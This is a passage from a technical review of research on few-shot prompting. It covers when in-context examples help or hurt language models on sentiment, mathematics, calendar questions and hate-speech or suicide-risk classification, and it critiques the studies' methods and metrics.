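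The data fit this account but do not establish it, mainly because nobody has measured the weights. Qiu and colleagues say the weights are not simply attention scores, so their plot of attention in two models does not measure them. Without a separate measurement, any large drop in accuracy can be attributed to a large m. The derivation that a correct example can have negative utility also assumes that error on plain inputs rises with m, which is close to what the derivation is meant to explain. Qiu and colleagues call the account an "explanatory abstraction".

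In their test of placement, with 28 of 32 examples altered, Llama 2 7B scored 58.1% when the altered examples came last and 72.9% when they were scattered, as if it gave more weight to recent examples. Llama 3.1 8B did better with the altered examples last (92.8%) than first (85.2%). The account can explain both results if the two models weight examples differently, but it did not predict either.

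A simpler possible explanation is that models copy labels from similar examples. *Z-ICL* (2022) put the test input among the examples with a wrong label, and models repeated that label over 70% of the time. They may do something similar with near matches. If "I can't say this film is wonderful" appears as an example labelled negative, a model that copies the label of the most similar example will also call "this film is wonderful" negative. Copying would also explain why ordinary examples hurt on altered sentences. Qiu and colleagues found that a longer negation did less harm when only a small share of the examples was altered, as one would expect if close resemblance matters.

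A model might also learn from negated examples to give the opposite of what the main adjective suggests, since that rule fits every one of them as well as "judge the whole sentence" does. If the model overlooks the negation, the prompt resembles those in the flipped-label experiments. A model that fully adopted this reversal would score far below 50% on plain sentences. No model scored that low, so reversal can explain at most part of the drop in accuracy.

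One could distinguish between these explanations by using negated examples that share no subject or wording with the test sentences. Copying should then largely disappear, while a shift in evidence or a learned reversal should remain. None of the three explanations fits the results for Gemma 4 2B and Qwen3.5 2B, which did worse on altered sentences as they saw more altered examples.

### Smaller effects in logic and mathematics

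For logic, the researchers used eight worked examples from ProverQA, a set of problems at three levels of difficulty, and averaged the results of five runs. The alterations did not change the worked reasoning. The table shows some results for the hardest level.

| Accuracy on hard problems (%) | No examples | Ordinary examples | 100% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 |
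| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.5 | 74.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 59.3 | 75.2 | 71.5 |
| Gemma 4 4B | 61.5 | 70.2 | 70.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 73.3 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 |

Here "hurt" means only that altered examples usually helped less than ordinary ones, though they were still usually better than none. On the easy and medium problems, all 12 models tested did better with altered examples than without examples. On the hard problems, three did worse, but two of those, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B, had also done worse with ordinary examples. The third, Llama 3.1 8B, was the only model that gained accuracy from ordinary examples but lost it with altered ones, and its loss of 1.1 points is well within the variation between runs.

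The mathematics experiment tested only the Llama 2 models, which date from 2023, with 16 examples. On the more complex problems, irrelevant numbers in every example cut the 7B model's accuracy from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the 13B and 70B models improved slightly. On the simple problems, the 7B model lost 9.4 points and the 70B model 6.4, but the 13B model gained 1.5. The paper doesn't report accuracy without examples for this task, so it is unclear whether the altered examples were worse than none.

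An older experiment found that distracting details in an example can be useful. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's code-davinci-002 one worked example, with or without an irrelevant sentence. Including the sentence raised accuracy on problems with distractions from 72.4% to 76.8%, and lowered it on ordinary problems only from 60.3% to 59.3%. The worked solution showed the model how to ignore the distraction, which a bare sentiment label cannot do. *Towards Effective In-context Cross-domain Knowledge Transfer via Domain-invariant-neurons-based Retrieval* (2026) reports that examples from an entirely different field can sometimes help as well, by supplying a pattern of reasoning the model can reuse.

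### Model size and generation

Larger models were generally harder to mislead, with exceptions. When every film review in the prompt was altered, Llama 2 70B lost 12.4 points of accuracy, while the 13B model lost only 2.7. Newer models were not always harder to mislead than older ones of similar size. Qwen3.5 9B lost 8.0 points, while the older Qwen2.5 7B lost 1.4.

The largest models of the newest families, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B, lost less than a point on plain film reviews. Those sentences were too easy to show much. The hard logic problems are better evidence, and on them the two models lost 1.3 and 0.5 points. They were also among the few models whose accuracy on altered reviews rose when they saw ordinary examples. Neither was among the strongest models available by late 2026. Qwen3.5 also ran with its optional reasoning mode switched off, so the experiments do not show whether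 reasoning before answering would protect the smaller models.

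## Worked solutions as examples in mathematics

A worked solution shows the steps that lead to an answer, so a model could learn a method from it that it couldn't learn from the answer alone. In 2022, worked solutions, known as chain-of-thought examples, raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on school word problems to 58.1%, from 17.9% with examples that gave only the answers. Researchers soon made them a standard part of the prompts they used to test models on mathematics.

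Three years later, *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the benefit had gone. Recent models solved mathematics problems about as well without examples, but a scoring error had hidden this. The paper tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion, two Gemma 2 models, Ministral-8B, and the older Llama 2 7B and Qwen-7B, all of which are now outdated. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school word problems that typically take three or four steps, and MATH, which has 5,000 high-school competition problems.

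Every prompt, with or without examples, included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`. The zero-shot models therefore wrote out their reasoning too, so the comparison shows only what the worked solutions add to that instruction. The PaLM comparison did not separate the effect of worked solutions from the effect of reasoning before answering, so some of its gain may have come from the reasoning alone.

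### A right answer marked wrong

Common testing programs for GSM8K, such as OpenCompass, take the last number in a model's output as its answer. But a model without examples often boxes its answer and then writes something more. In one case from the paper, the model correctly boxed 6 as the speed at which a woman called Marissa must walk the rest of her route, and the program read the answer as 12. An output with this fault might end like this:

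She has 6 miles left and one hour to walk them, so she must walk at \boxed{6} miles per hour to finish the 12-mile trail on time.

Last number in the output:   12   (marked wrong)
Number inside the box:        6   (marked right)
```

The standard worked examples end with a sentence such as "So the answer is 6." A model that copies this ending puts its answer last, where the scoring program looks for it. The examples can therefore raise the score without making the model better at arithmetic.

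Qwen2.5-72B scored 91.58% on GSM8K without examples under the old scoring and 95.83% under the corrected scoring. With eight examples it scored 95.75%. Out of 1,319 problems, the correction recovered 56 right answers, and the results with and without examples then differed by one problem.

Cheng and colleagues also masked parts of the examples with "xxx" while keeping the old scoring. Scores fell as they masked the questions, then the solutions as well, and finally the closing phrase "So the answer is", at which point the benefit disappeared. Some benefit remained when only the closing phrase was left, so the examples must have helped partly by showing the model how to end its answer.

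In these first tests, the researchers corrected the scoring only for the zero-shot prompt, which gave it an advantage over the prompts with examples. They used the corrected scoring throughout their later experiments, so those are the fairer test of whether examples improve reasoning.

### Better examples, same result

The eight standard examples might have been poor ones, so the researchers tried seven ways of choosing examples from the training problems, including random choice, similarity to the test problem, variety, and a preference for solutions with many steps. The models usually did no better than without examples, and on MATH they nearly always did slightly worse. The occasional gains on GSM8K were tiny. Prompts with four or six many-step solutions beat the zero-shot prompt by about 0.2 points, or roughly three problems.

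The next possibility was that the solutions were too simple for models that already reason well. The researchers replaced them with solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, and gave them to Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. The new solutions generally worked better than the standard ones. In a few settings they also beat the zero-shot prompt, such as when the 72-billion-parameter model saw six Qwen2.5-Max solutions before each MATH problem. But the improvements were small and inconsistent and required much longer prompts.

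Examples did significantly improve some weaker models, namely Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen-7B, and the corrected scoring rules out the boxed-answer error as the reason. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which are newer or larger than some of those models, did best without examples. Size alone can't explain which models benefit, since Llama 2 7B has more than four times as many weights as Qwen2.5-1.5B. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models were trained on so many worked solutions that a few more add nothing. This is plausible and would reconcile their results with those of 2022, but they did not test it by varying the training data.

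### Do the models ignore the examples?

To find out why the examples had so little effect, the researchers replaced half or all of the words in the example solutions with "XXX", or put the words in random order. In most settings, accuracy hardly changed. One of the examples is a problem about how long Kalinda and her mother will take to finish a 360-piece puzzle, and its shuffled solution is a long, meaningless string of words like "minute", "pieces" and "Kalinda".

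This result resembles the random-label experiment of 2022 but supports a narrower conclusion, because scrambling good solutions cannot remove a benefit if the model gained nothing from them. It still shows that a few nonsensical solutions do little harm. Large numbers of plausible but wrong solutions may do more harm, as they did in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples, and cite attention weights as further evidence. While Qwen2.5-7B was writing its answer, it gave little attention to the examples and much more to the instruction and the test problem. However, their main illustration shows only one attention head in the last layer on one problem. Low attention at this stage also doesn't prove that the examples had no influence, because the later positions of the instruction and the test problem could already hold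 information from them, as in the task-vector experiments.

The paper's error counts show that the examples affected the answers. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B got 183 problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 problems were wrong both times. Adding the examples fixed 92 answers and broke 91 others, so equal scores are weak evidence that examples had no effect. The model may still have learned nothing from them, because any change to a prompt can change the steps of a long calculation.

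### Reasoning models that do worse with more examples

Worked examples can do far more harm to reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model trained largely by rewarding correct final answers. DeepSeek-AI reports that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance" and advises users to describe the problem and the output format without giving examples. The claim appears in a short list of limitations, without figures.

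Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested worked examples on five open reasoning models, three from the Qwen3 family and two trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. For each test question, they retrieved the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000, with long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. On AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, one example lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points, and three lowered it by 4 to 8. Two of the models had been trained on solutions in this same style, so an unfamiliar style cannot explain their losses.

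The researchers propose two causes. In the first, which they call semantic misleading, the model treats a similar problem as the same problem and copies steps from its solution. In the second, a failure to transfer the strategy, the model does not extract a useful method from the example or applies the method wrongly.

The paper's illustration of copying is less convincing than it looks, because the step it presents as a mistake is correct. The test question is about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The example also uses the digits 1 to 8, but it is about the smallest difference between two four-digit numbers, and its solution splits the digits into two groups with sums near 18. The model's answer to the test question then states that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions must each add up to 18. This follows from divisibility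 by 11, which requires the difference between the two sums to be a multiple of 11. The digits total 36, so the difference is even, and it cannot exceed 16. It must therefore be zero, which makes both sums 18. A complete solution must also make the last digit even.

In the illustration of failed transfer, the model makes a real error. The task is to count the ways eight people can choose chairs from a row of sixteen so that nobody has a neighbour on both sides. In the example problem, no two people may sit next to each other, and the solution lists every forbidden pair. The model should have used the same method to list forbidden groups of three. Instead it forbade pairs, as in the example, which leaves 9 seatings instead of 2,907. This could equally count as copying, since the model took over the example's rule, so the two proposed causes are hard to separate.

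Another possibility is that long prompts distract these models regardless of content. The main comparison doesn't test this because it has no condition with unrelated solutions of equal length. The film-review experiment used neutral sentences for this kind of test.

### Using the examples and then removing them

The remedy starts from a simple observation. If x is the question, z the model's reasoning, y its answer and D the set of examples, then the examples can influence both the reasoning and the answer. Removing them once the reasoning is complete protects the second stage:

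```
examples kept:     P(z | x, D) × P(y | x, z, D)
examples removed:  P(z | x, D) × P(y | x, z)
```

This was better than keeping one example throughout, but worse than using none. Wang and colleagues therefore developed a longer procedure called Insight-to-Solve, or I2S. The model first compares the example problem with the new one. It then reads the example's solution and writes down which techniques should carry over. Finally, it solves the new problem using these notes, without seeing the example's solution. A version called I2S+ adds several rounds in which the model criticises and revises its reasoning.

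The table compares both versions with methods that use no examples. In self-refinement, the model revises its own answer. In the last column, the model solves each problem 32 times, and its most common answer is taken as final. This requires roughly as many model calls that include the question as I2S+ does.

| Accuracy (%) | Direct answer | Self-refinement | I2S | I2S+ | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
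| AIME, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 45.3 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 56.7 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| AIME, Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 34.7 | 41.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| GPQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.3 | 54.1 | 53.3 | 55.2 | 55.7 |
| GPQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.5 | 60.7 | 59.6 | 63.0 | 60.3 |
| GPQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 39.0 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 41.9 |

I2S+ beat direct answering every time, so the procedure stops the examples from doing harm. It is less clear how much the examples contribute, because self-refinement without examples beat plain I2S in four of the six rows, and voting beat I2S+ in four. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the extra computation. The fairest comparison for plain I2S is a vote of three, which uses the same number of calls that include the question. I2S beat it by 0.1 to 2.7 points.

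This work and that of Cheng and colleagues give nearly opposite explanations for why worked solutions fail: one is that strong models make too little use of the examples, and the other is that reasoning models follow them too closely. Both may be right for the models they tested. The reasoning models were also tested on harder problems and always given the closest available matches as examples, which are the easiest to confuse with the question. Earlier tests with formal languages had suggested that chain-of-thought examples can be brittle when the inputs change.

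Examples harm reasoning models on some tasks but help on others. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five sentiment levels rose from 76.77% to 91.29% with 30 examples. Unlike the answer to a competition problem, the boundary between a positive review and a very positive one depends on the people who rate them, and examples can show where it lies.

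### What examples add to calendar questions

*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tests calculations with dates and clock times, which makes it possible to examine such a gain more closely. For instance, one minute after 1:59 a.m. can be 3:00 a.m. on the night the clocks go forward. GPT-5 Pro wrote the 500 questions in the more realistic test set, and three people checked them. Each test question comes with examples of the same type, which give questions and answers but no worked steps.

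Gemma-2-9B rose from 12.0% with a minimal instruction to 41.4% with eight examples. The examples may not account for all of this gain, because the prompts that included them also explained the answer format and conventions in words. The second column below shows the effect of this explanation alone. The last column shows the effect of fine-tuning on about 60,000 artificial questions.

| Accuracy (%) | Minimal instruction | Rules in words | Rules + 2 examples | Rules + 4 | Rules + 8 | Fine-tuned |
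|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.0 | 30.2 | 36.8 | 38.8 | 41.4 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.2 | 13.2 | 41.0 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 41.6 |
| Phi-4 | 28.0 | 45.0 | 42.2 | 41.0 | 46.4 | 36.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 17.0 | 20.8 | 33.8 | 36.0 | 35.8 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 0.0 | 28.8 | 36.8 | 39.6 | 42.2 | 39.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 57.8 | 63.0 | 71.2 | 66.6 | 63.6 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 73.2 | 73.0 | 76.6 | 74.0 | 67.8 | – |

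Of Gemma's 29.4 points, 18.2 come from the written rules and 11.2 from the examples. Nearly all of Phi-4's points come from the rules, while Qwen2.5-7B gets 3.0 points from the rules and 38.6 from the examples. Cheng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B gained little or nothing from examples, so the results must differ largely because of the task.

Format explains only part of what the examples added. The benchmark separately counts answers in a valid form, whether or not they are correct. All of Gemma's answers were already in a valid form with the written rules, so the last 11.2 points must have come from something else. The share of Qwen's answers that were valid rose from 64.2% with the rules alone to 93.8% with eight examples, but the share of its valid answers that were correct also rose, from about 21% to 55%.

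The rest could be better reasoning or better knowledge of the benchmark's conventions. Consider a question that asks for the fifth business day after Wednesday, 4 March 2026, in London. In the artificial questions that supply the examples, counting starts on the next weekday and every such answer is set to nine in the morning. The expected answer is therefore:

```
2026-03-11T09:00:00+00:00
```

A model could calculate dates correctly and still count Wednesday as the first day, or give midnight as the time. One example would show the nine o'clock rule, and a few would show how to count. Since the examples contain no worked steps, they seem better suited to conveying such conventions than to teaching a method for handling clock changes. The experiment's scores do not separate errors of convention from errors of calculation, so they cannot settle this. A useful test would state every convention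 in full and then measure how much the examples still helped.

Examples can also show the wrong answer format. The artificial questions about calendar weeks have answers such as "2020-W53", but in the realistic test set the correct answer to the same type of question is a date. A model that followed its examples would presumably get those 25 questions wrong.

GPT-5 nano and Gemini score lower with more examples, probably because more of their answers are missing. Their runs produced 478, 456 and 412 answers with two, four and eight examples, and the benchmark counts every missing answer as wrong. Among the answers produced, GPT-5 nano's accuracy rises from about 80% to 82%, and Gemini's from 74% to 77%. The questions with missing answers may have been harder or easier than average, so these figures do not establish an improvement.

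The fine-tuning results modestly support Brown and colleagues' untested suggestion that examples teach a model fewer accidental regularities than fine-tuning does. Fine-tuned models scored between 74.6% and 86.6% on artificial questions like those in their training, but much lower on the realistic ones. Eight examples beat fine-tuning on the realistic set in three of the four models with results for both. In the fourth, Mistral, fine-tuning did better by more than nine points. The support is only modest because the fine-tuning used a single pass through the data and some runs had missing answers.

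### What developers recommend

Developers give different advice about when to use examples. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written when o3 and o4-mini were current, says that reasoning models need different prompts from its GPT models. Its advice on examples, as quoted by the programmer Willison, is "Try zero shot first, then few shot". The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says* adds that users should avoid telling these models to "think step by step", because they already do so. Wang and colleagues cite OpenAI as advising against chain-of-thought prompts, but OpenAI still allows examples when they prove necessary. OpenAI's general prompting guide, which now suggests GPT-5.5 as a default, still warns that reasoning and GPT models may need different prompts, although some techniques work with every model.

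Google gives almost the opposite advice, which is to always include examples, and Anthropic also recommends them. DeepSeek-AI takes the strongest position against examples, recommending none for its R1 model.

The advice conflicts less once the task is specified. For a mathematics problem with a single checkable answer, the evidence favours starting without examples, as OpenAI and DeepSeek-AI recommend, and stating the answer format in words. Google's recommendation is better supported when the right answer depends on a convention that the instruction omits or the model fails to apply, as with the calendar questions. Even there, Phi-4 did better with the written rules alone than with the same rules and two or four examples, so a developer would need to test both prompts on the model they plan to use.

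## Hate speech, toxicity and suicide risk

Experiments on hate speech, toxicity and suicide risk have had mixed results on whether examples help. Some of the apparent gains come from the model flagging more cases, or fewer, without getting better at distinguishing those it should flag from those it shouldn't. Hate speech looks similar to the calendar questions, where examples seemed to help by showing the model conventions it would otherwise have missed, because a moderation policy is also a set of conventions.

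### Contested labels and unequal errors

Hate speech has no agreed definition for in-context examples to illustrate. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, collected 20 definitions from research papers, platform policies, official documents and chatbots, and sorted their content into 14 elements. Almost all the definitions mention hostile content aimed at a group or an individual. Only some mention that hate speech can be implicit, describe its possible consequences, or make an exception for attacks on a person's opinions.

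People also disagree when they work from the same instructions. For *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) trained six students over three rounds to label about 11,500 posts. The students' agreement on toxicity was 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Earlier projects had reached 0.46 to 0.64. Other annotators would therefore have chosen different gold labels for some posts, and posts with debatable labels make poor in-context examples.

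Datasets also differ in their rules. In one dataset used in *From Specialization to Generalization* (Edman, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026), a post is "targeted" only if it attacks an individual. In other datasets, attacks on groups also qualify. The same labeled post can therefore be a correct example for one dataset and an incorrect one for another.

The two kinds of error also differ in how much harm they do. Atil and colleagues consider a missed toxic post worse than a false alarm, but a platform worried about censorship might not. A crisis service that misses someone at high risk may fail to help them in time, while a false alarm takes up a counsellor's attention. F1 does not measure this harm, so a prompt with a higher F1 may still be the worse choice.

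### Mixed results with familiar labels

Atil and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two Llama 3.1 models, all now outdated. For each post, they retrieved up to six similar posts from their training data as examples. Only GPT-4o got better at detecting toxicity, and it needed at least three examples. The models may have had little room to improve, since their F1 scores without examples were between 0.76 and 0.78 and the best fine-tuned classifier reached only 0.79.

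Edman and colleagues found no few-shot prompt that performed as well as their zero-shot prompt on Qwen3-4B. They do not publish the few-shot scores, so the size of the difference is unknown. They also cite a 2025 study by Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser, which found that examples did not help consistently across languages. Two of that study's three researchers also worked on the newer paper, so the two findings are not fully independent.

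The largest gain comes from Roman Urdu, Urdu written in the Latin alphabet without standard spelling. In *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, Zubair, Asif and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5, an old model, label 72,771 social media comments, 18% of them toxic. With five toxic and five harmless examples in the prompt, F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.86 and accuracy from 72% to 91%.

The paper's algorithm takes those ten examples from the same batch of 100 comments that the model then labels, so the prompt already contains a tenth of the answers. This inflates the result but probably doesn't explain most of it. The published averages imply that GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged about 33% of harmless comments without examples and 8% with them, while the share of toxic comments it caught fell from about 95% to 88%. Even if it got all ten leaked comments right, it wrongly flagged only about 9% of the other harmless comments and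 caught about 84% of the other toxic ones. The examples seem mainly to have stopped it from flagging ordinary Roman Urdu. (The abstract also reports a gain for Mistral-7B, from 0.56 to 0.67, but the results section does not include those figures.)

Very small models may also benefit from examples. *From BERT to Owen* (Mon Gomis, Fenollosa Arguedas and Lecumberri Arteta, 2025), a small study, found that eight examples raised the F1 of Gemma-3-1B on hate speech by 0.15 to 0.20. A fine-tuned Qwen model half its size still did better.

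### Do examples help most with unfamiliar labels?

If examples mainly convey conventions, they should help most when the model doesn't know the labels. Atil and colleagues got a result that fits this idea when they asked the same four models which social group a post was about, with 24 possible answers including "no target". Examples helped every model, and a single example raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.48 to 0.64. The 0.48 matches the model's zero-shot accuracy, but its zero-shot F1 was only 0.15, so it had done badly on most groups.

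Another possible explanation is that retrieved examples often carry the right answer for target groups, because two similar posts are usually about the same group. Their toxicity may still differ, since one may insult the group and the other defend it. Copying the label of a similar post would therefore work much better for target groups than for toxicity, just as it worked for bank requests but not for parity. The researchers found similar examples effective in early tests, but did not measure how well copying the retrieved labels would have worked without a language model.

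Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025), in *SMARTER*, provide evidence against the idea. They used three tasks:

- HateXplain sorts posts into hate, offensive and normal.
- Latent Hate sorts tweets into explicit hate, implicit hate and not hate.
- Implicit Hate sorts implicitly hateful tweets into six kinds, including irony, white grievance and language that presents a group as inferior.

The six kinds are the least familiar labels. The researchers gave models 16 examples per label, or 48 to 96 in total, and repeated each test with three random seeds, which presumably changed the examples drawn. The table shows macro-F1 without examples, then the average, lowest and highest macro-F1 with them.

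| Model | HateXplain, none | HateXplain, with examples | Latent Hate, none | Latent Hate, with examples | Implicit Hate, none | Implicit Hate, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | 0.29 (0.22–0.42) | 0.54 | 0.25 (0.17–0.34) | 0.42 | 0.15 (0.14–0.16) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 0.52 (0.47–0.60) | 0.60 | 0.63 (0.58–0.67) | 0.57 | 0.38 (0.30–0.51) |
| GPT-5-chat | 0.56 | 0.62 (0.61–0.63) | 0.51 | 0.60 (0.54–0.65) | 0.58 | 0.40 (0.29–0.51) |
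| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.54 | 0.55 (0.52–0.59) | 0.47 | 0.57 (0.54–0.60) | 0.49 | 0.48 (0.44–0.51) |

All four models scored lower with examples on the six-label task. Qwen's drop was negligible, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-chat lost almost 0.2, and even their best draws of examples scored below zero-shot. GPT-5-chat improved with examples on both three-label tasks. So unfamiliar labels are not enough to make examples useful.

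The six categories may be hard to demonstrate with examples. A tweet can be ironic and also express white grievance, but the dataset gives it only one label, and an example does not explain the choice. The paper's prompts also define every label, which leaves less for the examples to add. With examples, GPT-4o mini scores below random guessing, which would give roughly 0.33 with three labels and 0.17 with six. This suggests a more basic failure, such as unusable answers or a strong bias toward one label.

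The range of scores across sets of examples matters as much as the average. On HateXplain, GPT-4.1 scored 0.55 without examples and between 0.47 and 0.60 with them, so a team that tried only one set could have concluded either that examples help or that they harm.

Labelled posts helped more as training data than as examples in a prompt. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 256 examples per label, along with explanations that the model generated for right and wrong labels. It scored 0.64, 0.69 and 0.60 on the three tasks, higher than any prompted model's average. However, the model had already been trained on a general collection of toxic posts with explanations.

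### What a definition changes

Melis and colleagues tested how well a written definition conveys a policy without any examples. They used three datasets: HateCheck, which contains artificial test sentences; Learning from the Worst, which contains deliberately difficult posts; and Measuring Hate Speech, which contains real social media posts. Each dataset supplied 3,901 posts, 68% of them hateful. The researchers combined the elements from their collection into 17 definitions, such as a basic one and versions that also mention implicit hate or list protected characteristics. They also tried each dataset's own definition and no definition at all.

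| Macro-F1 (%) | No definition | Dataset's own definition | Best definition tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck, Llama 3 8B | 84.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| HateCheck, Mistral 7B | 78.6 | 75.1 | 81.7 |
| HateCheck, Flan-T5-XL | 72.2 | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| Learning from the Worst, Llama 3 8B | 72.1 | 73.9 | 74.2 |
| Learning from the Worst, Mistral 7B | 56.1 | 53.8 | 62.2 |
| Learning from the Worst, Flan-T5-XL | 61.0 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
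| Measuring Hate Speech, Llama 3 8B | 75.9 | 74.2 | 74.7 |
| Measuring Hate Speech, Mistral 7B | 79.1 | 77.1 | 78.2 |
| Measuring Hate Speech, Flan-T5-XL | 74.2 | 74.8 | 75.5 |

Using a dataset's own definition lowered the score in five of the nine cases, even though that definition should suit the dataset's labels best. The biggest drop, 8 points for Llama 3 on HateCheck, may be misleading. The researchers suspect that Llama 3 had seen HateCheck in training, which would inflate its score without a definition. The last column also somewhat overstates the benefit of definitions, because it shows the best of many definitions, chosen on the same posts used for the test.

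The wording of a definition matters even when its content stays the same. Llama 3 scored 74.2 with the definition from Measuring Hate Speech and 70.7 with the researchers' basic definition, although both contain the same elements. This 3.5-point difference is larger than many reported effects of examples.

Definitions also changed the kinds of error that models made. Adding one to Llama 3's prompt made it miss fewer hateful posts but wrongly flag more harmless ones. When Mistral's definition excluded attacks on a person's opinions or personality, its error rate on harmless but misleading posts fell from 34.8% to 23.3%, but its error rate on hateful posts with disguised spellings rose from 20.8% to 29.2%. The exclusion had nothing to do with spelling, so it seems to have made Mistral less likely to flag posts in general.

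No definition solved the problem of posts that quote hate speech to condemn it. Llama 3 misclassified 93.75% of them. A few well-chosen examples might work better, but Melis and colleagues did not test any.

### Transfer between datasets

Edman and colleagues tested whether a model can apply what it learns about hate speech from some datasets to another. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on about 650,000 examples from 36 English datasets and called the result HIPPO. They tested it on 17 tasks from nine of the datasets. Most are classification tasks, but in one the model has to rewrite toxic text, and in another it has to find the toxic words.

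For their leave-one-out test, they trained nine more models, each on all the training data except that of one test dataset, and tested each model on the dataset left out. Each model was therefore trained on a lot of labelled hate speech, but not on any examples of how labels are applied in the left-out dataset.

| Score (%) | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on the other datasets | Fine-tuned on all datasets |
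|---|---|---|---|
| Misogynistic or not (AMI18) | 59.8 | 78.4 | 81.0 |
| Hate, offensive or normal (HateXplain) | 46.8 | 60.1 | 69.5 |
| Kind of target (OffensEval20) | 43.0 | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| Targeted or not, and a second question (HatEval19) | 33.3 | 29.3 | 80.0 |
| Targeted or not (HASOC19) | 63.4 | 44.0 | 52.8 |
| Targeted or not (OffensEval20) | 72.8 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| Average of all 17 tasks | 50.4 | 56.4 | 70.3 |

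Training on the other datasets added 6.0 points on average, and a dataset's own training data added another 13.9. Eleven tasks improved when the model trained only on the other datasets, and six got worse. Three of those six ask whether a post is targeted, and the datasets have different rules for deciding this. About half of HatEval19's training posts are targeted, compared with 85% and 88% in the other two datasets. Training on HatEval19 itself raised the score from 29.3% to 80.0%, so the model could learn this convention from HatEval19's own data but not from the other datasets.

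Conflicting conventions do not fully explain the drop in performance. Even when the model was trained on HASOC19's and OffensEval20's own labels, it still did worse on the targeting question for those datasets than before fine-tuning.

These results show that broad fine-tuning can transfer to an unfamiliar hate speech dataset, though it is much less reliable than training on that dataset. They do not show that fine-tuning transfers better than examples in a prompt, because the paper reports no few-shot scores. The zero-shot prompts also left out the datasets' definitions and annotation guidelines, which were often unavailable. A few examples, or one sentence explaining that only attacks on individuals count as targeted, might have recovered part of the loss on HatEval19.

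### Patient narratives and AUROC

Studies of clinical text often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, for models that give each case a score, such as a probability of high suicide risk. The curve plots sensitivity (recall) against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold, the score needed for an alarm. The false alarm rate is 1 − specificity, where specificity is the share of negative cases that the model correctly labels as negative. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and usually reduces specificity.

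The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC therefore measures how well a model separates the two groups, regardless of the threshold.

In *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide*, Lho, Park and colleagues (2025) had models judge whether Korean psychiatric patients were depressed or at high risk of suicide. The models read what each patient had written about themselves when asked to complete unfinished sentences. The correct labels came from the patients' questionnaire scores. The few-shot prompts included four other patients' answers, two from each class.

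| AUROC | Suicide risk, no examples | Suicide risk, 4 examples | Depression, no examples | Depression, 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.723 | 0.720 | 0.754 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.721 | 0.720 | 0.714 | 0.736 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.635 | 0.704 | 0.731 | 0.700 |

For suicide risk, examples made no clear difference to GPT-4o or Gemini, while GPT-3.5 gained 0.069. But these figures are not independent of a threshold, because the models answered only 1 or 0. A positive case then outranks a negative one only when the model gets both right, and the two tie when it gives them the same answer. With sensitivity s and specificity p,

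```
AUROC = s × p + ½ × [s × (1 − p) + (1 − s) × p]
      = (s + p) / 2
```

This is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity at the single threshold the model uses. The researchers also trained conventional classifiers on numerical representations of the text, and the best reached 0.841 for depression. Those classifiers produce graded scores, so their AUROCs are not directly comparable with the language models'.

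### A moved threshold or better discrimination

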